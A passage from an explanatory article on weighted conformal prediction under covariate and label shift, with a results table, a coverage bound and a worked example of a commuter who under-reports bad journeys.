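|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated regression, 200 calibration cases | 92.3% | 42.8% | 5.0% |
| Simulated multilabel classification, 250 cases | 100% | 43.7% | 7.9% |
| Wealth from satellite images, new countries | 29.0% | 18.7% | 1.6% |
| Pictures of clothes, harder mix | 100% | 45.0% | 6.5% |

These are large improvements, although 7.9% is clearly above the target, and the satellite figure comes from repeatedly splitting data from only nine countries. The more reliable intervals are also wider, averaging 13.4 units in the first test, compared with 11.0 for ordinary weighting. With only ten calibration cases, the method found no acceptable cut-off in 93% of trials and returned no interval, so a user with five cases would seldom get one.

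Lou and Luo also prove that, with high probability,

true miss rate ≤ α + (error in the weights × dependence on the inputs) + conditional shift + sampling error

For the commuter who avoids unreliable days, giving all journeys equal weight makes the average error in the weights 0.6. At ±10 minutes, half the difference in miss rate between the two kinds of day is 17.5 points. The product of these two numbers is 10.5 points, which is the gap between 88% and 77.5%. If a method's intervals were equally reliable on both kinds of day, wrong weights would not create a gap.

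But wrong weights can go unnoticed. When the researchers estimated the weights for the clothing pictures from less informative inputs, the failure rate rose from 6.5% to 28.0%. The effective sample size stayed at about 80% of the number of cases, so it did not reveal the error.

Under the label shift described in the previous section, the weights depend on the outcome. In *Conformal Bayes under Label Shift*, Choi (2026) tested weights proportional to exp(βy) on simulated data. At β = 0.6, an outcome one unit higher gets 1.8 times the weight. Intervals with a 90% target covered 83.9% of outcomes without the weights and 90% with them.

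Choi also compared two ways of adapting the Bayesian forecast itself. With 50 observations and 50 inputs, adjusting the posterior over the model's parameters gave intervals 43% narrower than adjusting the forecast directly (6.6 units against 11.5). But weighting the calibration cases and leaving the forecast unchanged did almost as well as adjusting the posterior, so the 43% mostly reflects how badly adjusting the forecast directly did. The experiments used 2,000 calibration cases and a known β. The formula also omitted the new case's own weight, which is harmless with 2,000 calibration cases but not with five.

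### Nobody knows the weights of a hidden selection rule

The commuter who under-reports her bad journeys is a case of label shift if only the size of the error affects which journeys she logs. If she logs bad journeys a quarter as often as the others, giving them a weight of 4 and the others a weight of 1 would correct her intervals exactly. But we cannot infer the 4 from her log, just as we could not infer the film viewer's reporting habits from her reports. Given the same log, the ±10-minute interval covers 90% of her journeys if she logs everything, 82% if she logs bad ones half as often, and 69% if she logs them a quarter as often.

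The weights for covariate shift are easier to find, because they depend only on how the inputs of the logged journeys compare with those of all journeys, not on how long any journey took. If the log has too few rainy days, for example, it may also be missing delays. But if nothing recorded about a day predicts a delay, the logged days will look like the rest even when delays are missing.

A rule like this, which depends on the outcome, appears in the bound above as conditional shift, the difference between the log and real life in how outcomes depend on inputs. Lou and Luo stress that nobody can estimate this shift without labels from the new setting, and that every other diagnostic can look normal while the guarantee fails. They cite a proof by Qiu and colleagues that sets with guaranteed coverage under an unknown shift are necessarily uninformative. A person's mistakes in choosing examples,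 such as overlooking some of her options, are also missing from the record.

The log lacks outcomes for days picked at random. Nineteen such outcomes would be enough to give the commuter a 95% interval, and five would be enough for an 83% interval, without weights or any assumption about her habits.
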